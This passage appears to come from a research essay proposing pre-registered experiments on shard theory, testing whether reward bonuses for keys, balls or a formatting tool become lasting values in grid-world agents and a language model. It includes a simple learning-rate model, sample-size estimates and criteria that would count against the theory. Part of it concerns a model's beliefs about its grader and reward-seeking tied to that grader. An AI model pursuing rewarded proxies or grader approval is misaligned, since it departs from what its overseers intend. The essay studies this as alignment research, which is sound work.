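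The experimenter would then freeze the networks and run the tests for a valued subgoal. The most informative test puts the agent in a room with no door and a key in a glass box. Some agents might open any box they see, so the experimenter should measure how much more often they open a box with a key than an otherwise identical box with an unfamiliar object. Other rooms would differ from the training rooms to varying degrees, to show whether interest in the key fades as the context changes. If the agents could also sense a battery, as in the earlier devaluation test, filling it would show whether their interest in the key has its own trigger.

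Everyone involved should register predictions before training starts. Even a very simple model can supply some numbers. Let $w$ be the log-odds of fetching the key and $p$ the corresponding probability. For a policy with only this one weight, the average update is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\,G\,p(1-p) \approx \eta\,G\,e^{-w}, \qquad \text{so}\quad w \approx \log(\eta\,G\,t)$$

once $p$ is close to 1, where $t$ is the number of updates. The key-bonus group has $G = 1.31$ and the goal-only group has 0.81, so their log-odds differ by $\log(1.31/0.81)$, or about 0.48, however long they train. If that gap carried over to the test, and the goal-only agents opened the box for a useless key half the time, the key-bonus agents would do so about 62% of the time. The shared last phase would make the gap slightly smaller.

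That is a small effect for a bonus half the size of the final reward. A shard theorist who thinks rewarding the key turns it into a value of its own should predict a larger effect and say how large. The experimenter would also need many agents, because results depend on each agent's random starting weights, and repeating trials with one agent doesn't average out that influence. If agents in the same group typically differed by 25 percentage points, the experiment would need about 70 agents per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap.

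Grid-world agents have no beliefs about graders, so a second version would use a language model. A key would be a poor subgoal for the model, since it has read about keys. The experimenter could train copies of one model on the same programming tasks with the same final reward, and give some of them extra reward for running a particular formatting tool before submitting. The experimenter would then check whether those copies still run the tool when it no longer affects the program, when they have to find an unfamiliar command for it, and when training on documents like those of Højmark and colleagues has convinced them that the grader now penalizes it.

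### Results that would count against it

The account would fail most clearly if the agents that received a bonus for keys or balls showed no more interest in them than the other agents did, with enough agents tested to rule out a gap of more than a few points. That result would mean that past intermediate rewards were not shaping what these agents pursue. The ball-bonus group matters most because the ball never helped an agent reach the goal, so any interest in it must come from the bonus.

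Wide variation within the groups would be a different kind of failure. If some agents in every group opened the box almost every time and others never did, the agents might still have values, but their rewards would not predict which ones. Predicting values from rewards was the program's original aim. Shard theorists could test whether they do better than chance by comparing their registered predictions with those of someone who assumed all four groups would behave alike.

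If the agents picked up useless keys from the floor but didn't open boxes to get them, the rewards would have produced habits. Pope and Turner allow for habits in the early stages of a shard, so their theory could accommodate this result. It would still count against the claim that a rewarded means becomes something the agent wants, provided the agents had shown they could open boxes for other reasons.

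Shard theory predicts that an agent's interest in the key will weaken as rooms become less like the ones where the key led to reward. This claim about context could fail in two ways. If agents that clearly recognized the key pursued it equally hard everywhere, their value would be broader than the theory predicts. If their interest varied in ways that no short list of features could predict, "context" would just be a name for the variation.

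The worst result for the account would be if copies of the language model that had run the tool thousands of times for reward stopped as soon as they believed the grader penalized it. Shard theorists could answer that training had built a shard for pleasing the grader, but they would need to have registered that prediction beforehand, along with the situations in which the shard would stay inactive.
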